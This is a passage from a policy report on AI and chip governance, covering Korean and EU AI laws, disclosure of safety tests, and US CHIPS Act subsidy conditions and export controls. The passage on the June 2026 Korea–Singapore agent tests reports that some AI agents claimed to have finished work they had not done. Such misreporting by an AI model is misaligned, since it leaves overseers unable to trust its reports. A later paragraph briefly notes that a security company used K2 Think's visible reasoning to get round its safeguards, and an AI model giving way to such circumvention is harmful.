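### South Korea's list of 42 models

Public testers can fill gaps in what developers disclose if they publish their findings. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 but published very little about individual models for its first year and a half. Lee Na-yeon reports that a list of 42 evaluated models, released in May 2026, gave the models' names and the types of test but no results.

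The one named result was for a Kakao model. On 29 December 2025 South Korea's science ministry announced the first safety evaluation of a Korean model with the country's own tools. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. The result favoured the Korean company, but the other two models were well over a year old by then and easy to beat.

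Lee Na-yeon also reports the industry's explanation for the silence, that named results would have exposed differences in quality between the global companies' models and Korean ones, including those in the ministry's contest. Such silence is to be expected from a body whose parent ministry has a stake in the reputation of some of the models it tests. But this explanation is only the industry's guess, and others are plausible. The institute is new and may distrust its early measurements, or developers may have co-operated on condition that it kept quiet.

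In June 2026 the institute published a full report, with detailed figures for the first time, on tests it had run with Singapore's institute on whether AI agents leak data. The agents often did their tasks well but handled sensitive data carelessly, and some reported finishing work they had not done. The institute identified the models only as A, B and C. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from then on unless the developer refused, and said that some companies might ask to stay anonymous.

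The exception could undo much of the promise, because developers with good results will agree to publication and those with bad results can refuse. The published record will then make the average model look safer than it is. The institute could limit the damage by naming every developer that refused. Anonymous reports avoid the problem and are useful to researchers, but they don't help a ministry or a hospital decide whether to use a particular model. When the science ministry released the contest scores in August, two months after the promise, it still combined the safety marks with the rest of the Korean test in a single figure.

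### Chemical reports and national core technology

Information about AI tests is still kept secret mostly by habit and consent rather than by law. In South Korea's chip industry, a dispute over workers' air quality ended with a law that forbids officials to publish relevant information.

Korean employers have to measure harmful substances in the workplace regularly and report the results to the labour ministry. In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked at Samsung's chip plant in Giheung, died of leukaemia in her early twenties. Her father's campaign grew into a movement of sick workers and bereaved families. They needed evidence of what people had been exposed to in order to win compensation, and the employers' reports were the best available.

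Two court rulings strengthened the families' legal position. In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled on a claim by a woman who had developed multiple sclerosis after working in a Samsung display factory. It held that judges should count a company's or ministry's refusal to release workplace information in the worker's favour. In February 2018 the Daejeon High Court ordered the labour ministry to release the reports on Samsung's Onyang plant to the family of a worker who had died of leukaemia. The ministry then decided to release reports on other plants too, and not only to families.

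Samsung challenged the decision before a court and an appeals commission. It also asked the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy whether the reports contained "national core technology", a legal category for know-how whose leak abroad could seriously harm the country's security or economy. In April 2018 the ministry's experts decided that the reports for three plants did. Within days, the court and the commission suspended the release. In August 2019 the court ruled that details such as the names of processes and where workers carried them out should stay secret.

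The ministry that promoted chip exports decided what the ministry responsible for workers' health could publish. Because the two ministries were separate, the public could at least see that they disagreed.

On 2 August 2019, South Korea's National Assembly amended the law on protecting industrial technology. Japan had restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea a month earlier and removed the country from its list of trusted trading partners the day the amendment passed, so few people wanted to oppose a law to protect chips. Since February 2020, the law has barred public bodies from disclosing information about national core technology unless disclosure carries no risk of harm to national security or the economy, with no exception for health. People who obtained such information lawfully also face up to three years in prison if they use it for another purpose. Campaigners pointed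 out that a worker's lawyer might now commit a crime by sharing a report with a journalist, and they challenged the law in the Constitutional Court.

### The case for secrecy, and how far it applies to AI

Samsung had a serious argument. Besides listing exposures, the reports showed the layout of production lines and named the chemicals used at each stage. A competent rival could have worked out part of the manufacturing process from them. At the time, Chinese companies were building their first large memory-chip factories, and chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. The labour ministry already had the reports and could act on them. Samsung could also argue that applicants with no connection to a sick worker did not need the details.

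Inspectors can use a secret report only if they know what to look for, and the families suspected illnesses that the ministry had not linked to the work. Partial publication was also possible. In May 2019 the state's occupational safety agency published a study of about 200,000 chip workers that revealed nothing about how chips are made. It found that women in the industry were 1.71 times as likely to die of leukaemia as women in general.

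AI developers make similar arguments. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral as saying it keeps its training data and methods proprietary, even for models whose weights it releases. This secrecy protects real commercial value, although Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus project has released both. Some safety information can also help attackers. K2 Think originally showed users its full reasoning, including the rules it was applying, and within hours of launch a security company used this to get round its safeguards.

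These are reasons to withhold how a model was built, the details of its safeguards and the exact questions in a weapons test, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the test's result. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a finding that it gives an amateur no useful help with a pathogen. If the model is open-weight, the rival can also download it and run its own test. LG, SK Telecom and Mistral had all released model weights by the end of October 2026, so they have little to lose by publishing scores.

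Governments could also borrow the Supreme Court's 2017 rule that doubts count against the party that withholds information. A ministry that runs a contest or buys a model could treat a test with no published result as if it had not been run.

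## AI laws softened or delayed for domestic industry

The Korean secrecy law of 2019 protected an established chip industry, whereas governments that wrote AI laws from 2023 onwards were often trying to protect an industry they did not have yet. The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case, because the governments that wanted weaker rules put their request in writing.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

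The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on developers of foundation models too, whatever their customers used the models for. Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member governments.

In November 2023 French and German negotiators asked to drop the rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting early. The two governments argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Italy then joined them in a paper to the other negotiators, France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed that:

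- every developer would provide a model card for each foundation model, with details such as its size, intended use, limits and the results of security tests
- a European body could help to write guidelines and check the cards, and the authority would make suspected violations public
- nobody would face penalties at first, though the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches
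- the same rules would apply to every developer, with no stricter tier for the most powerful models.

The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but only the card would have been mandatory. Developers would not have had to run any particular test, and the cards would have followed "best practices within the developers community", so companies would have set their own standard.

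On legal grounds, they argued that the risks come from applications of AI and not from the technology, which was also the thinking behind the Commission's 2021 proposal. Their industrial reason was that they wanted European companies to emerge that could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", a phrase that combines industrial policy with a prestige motive.

France, Germany and Italy opposed a stricter tier for the American giants even though it would have spared Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three governments feared customers would then trust the smaller European developers less. They evidently thought customers would see strict rules as a sign of safety, and they preferred light rules for everyone to giving only their rivals that advantage.

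### How much lobbying explains

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, traced the contacts between the start-ups and the governments. Mistral had only 22 employees. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded in April 2023. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it urged the government to regulate applications rather than models, a position Germany then took.

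Officials also cared about prestige. In April 2023 an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering AI so widely. Officials wrote the memo for colleagues, so it is better evidence of this motive than a speech would be.

Meetings alone don't prove influence, and the campaigners were arguing for a position. But there is also some testimony from industry: Stanislas Polu, who founded the French start-up Dust, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and heard the president announce a policy based on it the next.

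National champions were probably only one of several reasons for the U-turn. Large American companies also lobbied against rules for foundation models, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes. Italy signed the paper too, although *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) links only Germany and France to a local AI company. National champions therefore probably mattered more in Paris and Berlin than in Rome.

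As a minister in 2022, Cédric O told a conference in New York, "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 companies, which warned that the act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He had changed jobs by then, but Parliament had also added the duties on models, so his new job can't explain the whole change in his views.

### What the December deal kept

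Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after some 36 hours of talks. The law that came out of it differs a good deal from the paper:

| | Proposal of the three governments | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One set of rules for all | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Basic duties | A model card | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
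| Tests for severe risks | One possible entry on the card | Compulsory in the upper tier |
| Open models | No special treatment | No duty to document, unless the model is in the upper tier |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began |

A model falls into the upper tier automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also add an equally capable model that took less computing. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers in this tier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can enforce these duties, which are close to the Seoul commitments.

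The three governments lost on the main question, but Corporate Europe Observatory still counted the deal as a victory for industry because it dropped most of the binding obligations that Parliament wanted. Few developers had to do more than document their models. Experts thought at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold for stricter rules, according to Verdict. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the act "perfectly manageable for us", and his counterpart at Aleph Alpha was also content.

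The exemption for open models went further than its supporters' reasoning justified. Supporters argue that an open developer already shows the public how its model works, but published weights don't show which tests the developer ran. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current legal text, requires the documentation to include the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". A developer that publishes the weights of a model below the threshold has no duty to record its tests for the regulator, though it still has to publish a summary of its training data.

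The rule on adapted models probably matters more for sovereign AI. A developer that adapts someone else's model takes on duties of its own only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then it has to document only its changes. CNAS found that most state-backed models with a known origin are adapted from foreign open-weight models. Most governments that build models this way will never reach the threshold, however capable the adapted model is.

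### Mistral under the code of practice

Two months after Parliament and the governments settled the text of the EU AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules in the name of European sovereignty. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Whether or not it had, Microsoft, Google and every other large company with a model below the threshold gained from an argument made on behalf of small European companies.

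Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. That month, Mensch joined other chief executives in an open letter that asked the EU to pause the act for two years, and his company, Mistral, then agreed to sign the code. The Commission's list of signatories also includes Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known American open-weight models, refused to sign. On this evidence, a national champion was no more resistant to the code than a private American rival.

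The effect of signing the code is harder to tell. Its safety chapter applies only to models in the upper tier. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing if publication would not reduce risk. These rules may explain why the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Mistral in June 2026. For the first year, the Commission also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every promise.

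Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October Mistral had outsiders test Large 4 before releasing the weights, as one would expect if the law were working. A model that strong almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the exemption for open models would not have covered it. But Mistral also sold the model on its hacking skill, so it might have run those tests without the law. The AI Office may have seen results on other dangers in private.

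### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the act again in 2026, this time mainly to delay the rules on uses of AI. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

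Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, border control and critical infrastructure, 16 months late. For AI inside products such as lifts and toys they start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The reasons that legislators gave in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) differ from one change to the next:

| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
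| Later dates for high-risk systems | Standards and national authorities were not ready |
| Lighter duties for companies that have just outgrown "small" status | Paperwork weighs on them almost as much as on small companies |
| Machinery moved out of the full high-risk rules | The act overlaps with the law on machinery |
| Combined standards for products under several laws | Competitiveness and innovation |
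| More testing of high-risk products in real conditions | Innovation |

The new dates are partly justified, because a manufacturer can't easily prove that its system is accurate enough if no one has yet written the standard for accuracy or appointed the body that checks it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation, though standards bodies themselves caused some of the lateness.

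The Commission's original proposal followed this reason more closely than the final law does. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the mechanism). Legislators dropped the link to standards and guidance and kept the latest dates. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties will no longer start sooner if standards are ready early.

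The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) opens with Europe's competitiveness and lighter regulation, and estimates savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared", though a delay of six months and a delay of two years would seem to be two such options. It also said that more testing in real conditions would help "European key industries such as the automotive industry".

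Still, the delay is a poor example of protecting domestic companies, because American and Chinese sellers get the same extra time as European ones. It also left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that it did not affect the duties already in force. The Omnibus therefore postponed protection against discrimination, faulty products and similar harms, while tests for the severe risks in the Seoul commitments remained compulsory in the EU.

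### South Korea: a law in force and fines on hold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes AI. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists support for research, data infrastructure, training, start-ups and expansion abroad. The regulatory part covers labels for generative AI, duties for "high-impact" uses, and safety duties for high-performance systems. Park, a reporter for the newspaper Edaily, wrote that an amendment in force since 21 July also requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and that the National Assembly was still working on bills to help the industry.

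South Korea's science ministry wrote the detailed rules for the AI Basic Act, enforces them and runs the national AI model contest. It planned the rules around "minimum necessary regulation" (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the law's duties but promised to suspend the fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). According to the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. Officials have said they may extend this period depending on international standards and market conditions.

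Prestige may have helped the law pass on time. Newspapers described it as the first of its kind in the world, or the second after the EU's, and a country earns that title when the law takes effect, even without fines. Prestige could therefore explain why the date was kept while the penalties were suspended. So could the ministry's stated reason, which was to let companies learn the new rules before punishing them.

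The highest fine is only 30 million won (about $22,000), less than a thousandth of the 40 billion won it cost to lease one contest team's latest batch of chips.

Safety duties apply to systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times the European threshold. Their operators have to manage risks over the system's whole life, protect users and report to the ministry, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The contest teams' chip allowances give a rough idea of whether any of their models is covered. In the first half of 2026 each team had the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 can do about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision most developers train with, and large training runs typically achieve some 40 per cent of that. If a team had used every chip for a single model for six months (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds), it would have performed

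768 × (2.3 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

operations, about a ninth of the Korean threshold. No team trained for the full six months, and a team with a large stock of its own chips could have done more, but it would have needed about nine times its allowance. The August models were therefore almost certainly outside the safety duties, unless the ministry used another route. The law firm Baker Botts, describing the draft rules, mentions that officials could also designate a system as high-risk.

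By the same calculation, an August model is close to the EU's threshold. If a Korean team offered its model in Europe, EU regulators might therefore require tests that its own government, which paid for the chips, does not.

Korean officials may have copied the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the same figure for its reporting duty, rather than choosing it to spare the ministry's contestants. With the 10,000 chips expected for the frontier programme, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations even if the newer chips are no faster than a B200. A model from that programme would be the first state-backed Korean model to come clearly under the law. The programme starts in March 2027, two months after the earliest date on which the ministry could begin to impose fines. If officials extend the suspension, they will spare a model in which the state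 is due to hold a stake.

Lawyers in Korea have been more concerned with other gaps. Kim Dong-won reports that at an event in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee argued that companies could not tell who has which duties, and that victims have no procedure to follow when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

### Japan and the United States

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. The law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, committed the state to support research, data and computing, and asked companies to cooperate. It imposes no fines, but officials can investigate and give advice if AI harms people's rights. The government justified the law by saying that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, that many citizens were uneasy about the technology, and that existing laws already dealt with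 much of the harm. The law did not weaken any binding AI duties, because Japan had none. But developers in the GENIAC programme have only voluntary guidelines to follow unless officials attach conditions to their support.

The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found too burdensome. He argued that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that American companies must be free to win the AI race. Yet it was a state law, California's of September 2025, that came closest to making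 the Seoul commitments binding. It requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework. Few start-ups earn that much, so concern for start-ups is a weak reason to oppose this law.

### Are early rules hardest on newcomers?

Defenders of lighter rules argue that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small developers most and protect the leaders from competition. If tests for severe risks cost €2 million regardless of the model's size, they would take 10 per cent of a €20 million model budget but only 0.2 per cent of a €1 billion one.

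The size of the burden is less clear. Hacker (2023), a German law professor, cited a study estimating that compliance would cost about 1 per cent of total development costs for models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold the EU later adopted. He thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay that. The estimate may be too low, because it comes from a think tank that favoured regulation and nobody had yet had to comply. But it would have to be at least ten times too low to threaten a company raising hundreds of millions of euros.

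He also argued that it is cheaper to fix a fault once, in the model, than a thousand times in the products that companies build on it. Most small AI companies buy or download a foundation model rather than train one. Under the three governments' plan to regulate only applications, they would have had to deal with faults they did not cause and could not see.

Helping small companies justifies some exemptions much better than others. A computing threshold protects newcomers only while they are small, and Mistral seems to have outgrown Europe's threshold within three years. Lighter paperwork is also limited to smaller companies. But the later dates for high-risk systems and South Korea's suspended fines apply to Google and Samsung as much as to any start-up, so governments need another reason for them. In Europe, one such reason is that standards are missing. In South Korea, the ministry can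 say that the rules are new, but that argument becomes weaker each time it extends the suspension.

The Commission can also raise the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. CSET's examples of models above it in 2025 were all American: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As European developers reach that level, they have a reason to ask for a higher one. The Commission has to adjust the threshold as the technology changes, and models that once led the field do become ordinary. But raising it could also spare a national champion, and few voters would notice the change in a technical act.

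## Conditions on chip subsidies and chip exports

An AI law applies to every developer in a market, but a government can also set terms only for the companies it pays or licenses. South Korea and Britain could require early access to models in return for public computing power, but neither has enforced such a term, so there is little direct evidence on whether one would hold. American chip policy offers a close comparison. Since 2022 the United States has offered chipmakers billions of dollars with conditions attached and has decided which foreign customers may buy the chips that train AI models.

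### Why a government stops enforcing its own terms

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state firms in socialist economies kept losing money because the state always rescued them. He called this a soft budget constraint, meaning a spending limit nobody expects the state to enforce. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other commitment problems, in which a threat makes sense in advance but not when it must be carried out.

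Conditions on a subsidy can soften in the same way. Suppose a government promises a company a grant of 8 in four equal payments, for a project it values at 10. The company breaks a condition, and the government puts the harm at 5. Its only penalty is to stop paying, which ends the project. It then keeps the money it has not yet paid but loses the project, so

cost of stopping = 10 − money not yet paid

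| Payments already made | Money not yet paid | Cost of stopping | Does the government enforce the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | No |

The government cares about the condition as much at the end as at the start, but each payment gives it more to lose by enforcing it. A company that understands this can safely break the condition once the second payment arrives.

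The example also suggests some remedies. If the government pays the whole grant on completion, the cost of stopping stays at 2, but only a company that can finance the work itself could accept such a deal. Threatening a fine or a pause is more believable than threatening cancellation because it costs the government less to carry out. Letting one company off also leads others to expect the same, which is a reason to enforce the conditions even at a loss.

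Backing many projects also helps, because a government can drop one of them much more easily than it could drop a single national champion. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) describes ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research. By September 2021 it had spread $3 billion over 1,294 projects, about $2.3 million each. It pays in stages and can withdraw money from projects that miss their targets, though the paper does not report how often it does. The Korean contest began with five teams, and the ministry did remove one of them, Naver.

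Mazzucato and Rodrik support attaching conditions to subsidies. They define a condition as something a company must do that the subsidy does not already reward and that the company would normally see as an extra cost. Their four main types concern access to the resulting products, the direction of the company's work, profit sharing and the reinvestment of profits. Safety is not one of them, but it would fit best under direction. They argue that officials need enough independence to discipline companies and enough contact with them to know what to ask for. Their cases illustrate what governments have tried, but they did not choose the cases at random or measure whether the conditions worked.

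### What the CHIPS Act asked for

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. According to the CHIPS Program Office (2023), which ran the scheme, the act provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion for factories. The office invited applications in February 2023.

The conditions came from two places. Congress wrote some of them into the law, including a ten-year limit on expanding chip production in China and other "countries of concern". The Commerce Department added others in its notice to applicants, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*:

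- A company that wanted more than $150 million in direct funding had to show how its factory and construction workers would get child care.
- Above the same amount, it had to share any cash flow well above its own forecasts, up to 75 per cent of the award.
- The department would pay as the company reached agreed milestones in construction and training.
- Each company had to submit a climate and environmental plan, as well as workforce plans that put into detail a looser requirement in the law.

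The child care requirement came from the department, although Axios (2025) reported that the law itself required it. This mattered later because a department can drop its own conditions without asking Congress.

Mazzucato and Rodrik also pointed out in 2023 that the act was unclear about what would happen if an audit found a problem, except under the China provisions. For those, the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America* confirms that the government could take back the whole award. It also states that a company could not raise the capacity of an advanced factory in a country of concern by more than 5 per cent, or of an older type of factory by more than 10 per cent. The rule measured expansion by added cleanroom or other floor space. Companies also had to report significant expansion plans even if they thought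 an exception applied (Federal Register, 2023).

### Environmental review in 2024

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving or funding them. Of all the conditions, this is the closest to a safety test before release. Chipmakers lobbied against the requirement, and industry groups argued that reviews could take years and delay the factories, as Manufacturing Dive reported. According to Semafor, Democrats were divided over an exemption, which some thought would undermine climate policy.

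Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), which Biden signed on 2 October 2024, created three ways for a subsidised factory to avoid the review:

- construction had started by the end of 2024
- the support was a loan or a loan guarantee
- grants made up no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost.

The department had expected most grants to cover 5 to 15 per cent of a project's cost, so the exemption for grants below 10 per cent could by itself apply to a large share of them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was just over that limit, at about 10.2 per cent of the $65 billion it had then pledged to spend in Arizona, but TSMC could still be exempt because it had started building in 2021.

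Under the exemption, state permits still applied, and so did federal review if a factory needed another federal decision, such as a permit to fill wetlands. But companies no longer had to complete a review simply for accepting a subsidy. The government had signed few final awards by then, so little of the grant money was at stake. It wanted the factories, and the review would have delayed the start of work. The same president had set the other conditions, so a change of government can't explain the decision.

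### Intel's grants become shares

Intel signed the largest award in November 2024, for up to $7.865 billion. It had also won about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. By the summer of 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of the larger award. The new administration had been looking since at least March for ways to remove conditions it considered "woke", according to Axios.

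In August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government would pay the money already promised and "get equity in return for it" (Michigan Public, *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, 2025). On 22 August Intel (2025) announced that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The price, $20.47 a share, was below the market price. The $8.9 billion included no new money, only the unpaid $5.7 billion of the grant and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave.

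Five days later the two sides amended the grant agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the stock market regulator, lists what changed. The table combines it with the earlier history:

| Condition | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on expanding production in China and similar countries | The CHIPS Act | Kept, including for Intel |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | The CHIPS Act | Kept, including for Intel |
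| No use of the award for dividends or share buybacks | The CHIPS Act | Kept, including for Intel |
| Federal environmental review | The 1969 law | Congress exempted many projects in October 2024 |
| Workforce plans, including child care | Partly the CHIPS Act, mostly the department | Dropped for Intel, except where the law requires them |
| Profit sharing | The department | Dropped for Intel |
| Payment by milestone | The department | Dropped for Intel, which received $5.695 billion at once |
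| Climate and environmental plan | The department | Probably dropped for Intel, along with "most other restrictions" |

Intel had to certify that it had spent at least $7.865 billion, the amount of the original award, on the projects. So the government could still check that the money had gone into factories, but it could no longer withhold a payment until Intel finished the next stage.

The conditions on Intel that survived were the ones Congress had written, and all of them concern foreign rivals or the misuse of funds. An essay by neiscenter, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, distinguishes social conditions, such as worker protection and environmental standards, from geopolitical ones, which restrict where companies can expand production and how they transfer technology. Intel's geopolitical conditions remained, but most of the social ones were dropped. The China limits had support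 in both parties, a clear penalty and a simple measure, floor space. A safety test for AI models would start with none of these advantages, although a government could supply the penalty.

The soft budget constraint explains only part of what happened. The administration disliked the child care rule on principle and wanted to remove it months before it owned any Intel shares. The dropped milestones fit the theory better. By then Intel had postponed its Ohio factories by about five years, so tying payments to construction would have withheld money from a financially troubled company that the government was determined to save. The government paid in full instead. Intel could still have to repay some or all of the award if it breaks a remaining condition.

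Owning shares in Intel gives the government a direct but weak financial reason to go easy on the company. If it made Intel repay $1 billion, its 9.9 per cent stake would lose roughly $100 million in value. The risk of losing the only American company that both develops and makes the most advanced processors in the United States is a much stronger reason for leniency.

The government also gave up some oversight of the company. It has no board seat and no right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. In exchange, it got a new protection for domestic manufacturing, a five-year option to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share. It can use the option only if Intel's stake in its own factory business drops below 51 per cent, which would discourage Intel from selling the factories. There is no equivalent condition for workers or the environment.

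Mazzucato and Rodrik might still approve of part of the deal. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) criticised schemes in which private companies profit while the state "bears most of the real risk". Payments under the original profit-sharing clause were capped and due only if a project did much better than forecast, but with shares, taxpayers gain whenever the company does well. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration saw the act as a giveaway and hoped to make a profit from it.

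Intel may be a special case. GAO, Congress's audit office, mentions an August 2025 amendment to only one recipient's six projects, evidently Intel's. Lutnick had said in June that the government was renegotiating other awards too. His example, in Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Says US Is Reworking US Subsidy Awards to Chipmakers* (2025), was TSMC's decision to invest another $100 billion without more public money. A government can therefore renegotiate to get more from a company as well as less, and it asked TSMC for more investment.

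### Did the conditions slow the factories?

In 2023 the American journalist Ezra Klein criticised the subsidy notice as an example of "everything-bagel liberalism", in which a government adds so many worthy goals to a project that it may fail at the main one. Mazzucato and Rodrik share some of this worry, warning that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation. They recommend that governments set a clear goal and let companies decide how to reach it.

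The largest projects did run late, but mostly for other reasons:

| Factory | Original start of production | What happened | Main reason the company gave, or that reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 2024 | Postponed in July 2023 to 2025; production began in late 2024 | Too few skilled workers |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | Postponed to 2026 | Too few customers |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | Postponed in February 2025 to 2030 or 2031 | Weak demand and the need to save money |

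TSMC announced its delay more than a year before it signed its award, so no condition was binding on it yet. The company also lacked the trained workers that the much-criticised workforce plans were supposed to provide. Intel's August announcement removed most of the conditions but gave no earlier date for Ohio.

Chip factory construction in the United States was slowing long before the act. John VerWey, in a 2021 study for CSET, found that new American chip factories took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to mass production, about a year less than its factory in Arizona. Japan attached far fewer conditions, though it did require ten years of continued production. The Japanese factory also makes older, simpler chips, so the comparison does not isolate the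 effect of the conditions.

Environmental review is a more likely cause of delay. The memory-chip maker Micron announced a huge complex near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and hoped to start work in 2024. It completed a full federal and state environmental review in late 2025 and broke ground in January 2026. The site has extensive wetlands, so Micron would have needed a state review and a federal wetlands permit even without the subsidy. The critics are probably right about long reviews before construction, but this record does not show that child care plans or profit sharing delayed any of the large factories. Those conditions may have deterred other companies from applying.

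For AI safety, the length of the test matters more than the number of conditions. A developer can keep improving a model while a tester examines it, whereas a builder has to wait to pour concrete if a review might move the building. A month's wait for a model evaluation would not be comparable to Micron's three-year wait.

### A share of chip sales to China

Export controls reverse the usual relationship between government and company, because the company needs the government's permission to sell. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, arguing that the chips would help China modernise its armed forces, develop weapons and expand surveillance. A year later it also required licences for sales to dozens of other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

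These security conditions determine who gets chips. Conditions on model safety would govern what buyers build with them, for example by requiring tests for dangerous abilities on any model trained on the chips. American export policy has been almost entirely about security.

American policy on chip exports to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Lawyers pointed out that American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence application and that the constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August Nvidia said the government had still not published a regulation to put the deal into effect, and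 Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chips.

In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the measure of computing power used in the controls. The government's share rose to 25 per cent. New rules in January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States, where a laboratory would check their performance and a 25 per cent tariff would apply. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Buyers had to have procedures to keep out unauthorised users and could not use the chips for military purposes. The rules do not require anyone to test the models that buyers train on the chips.

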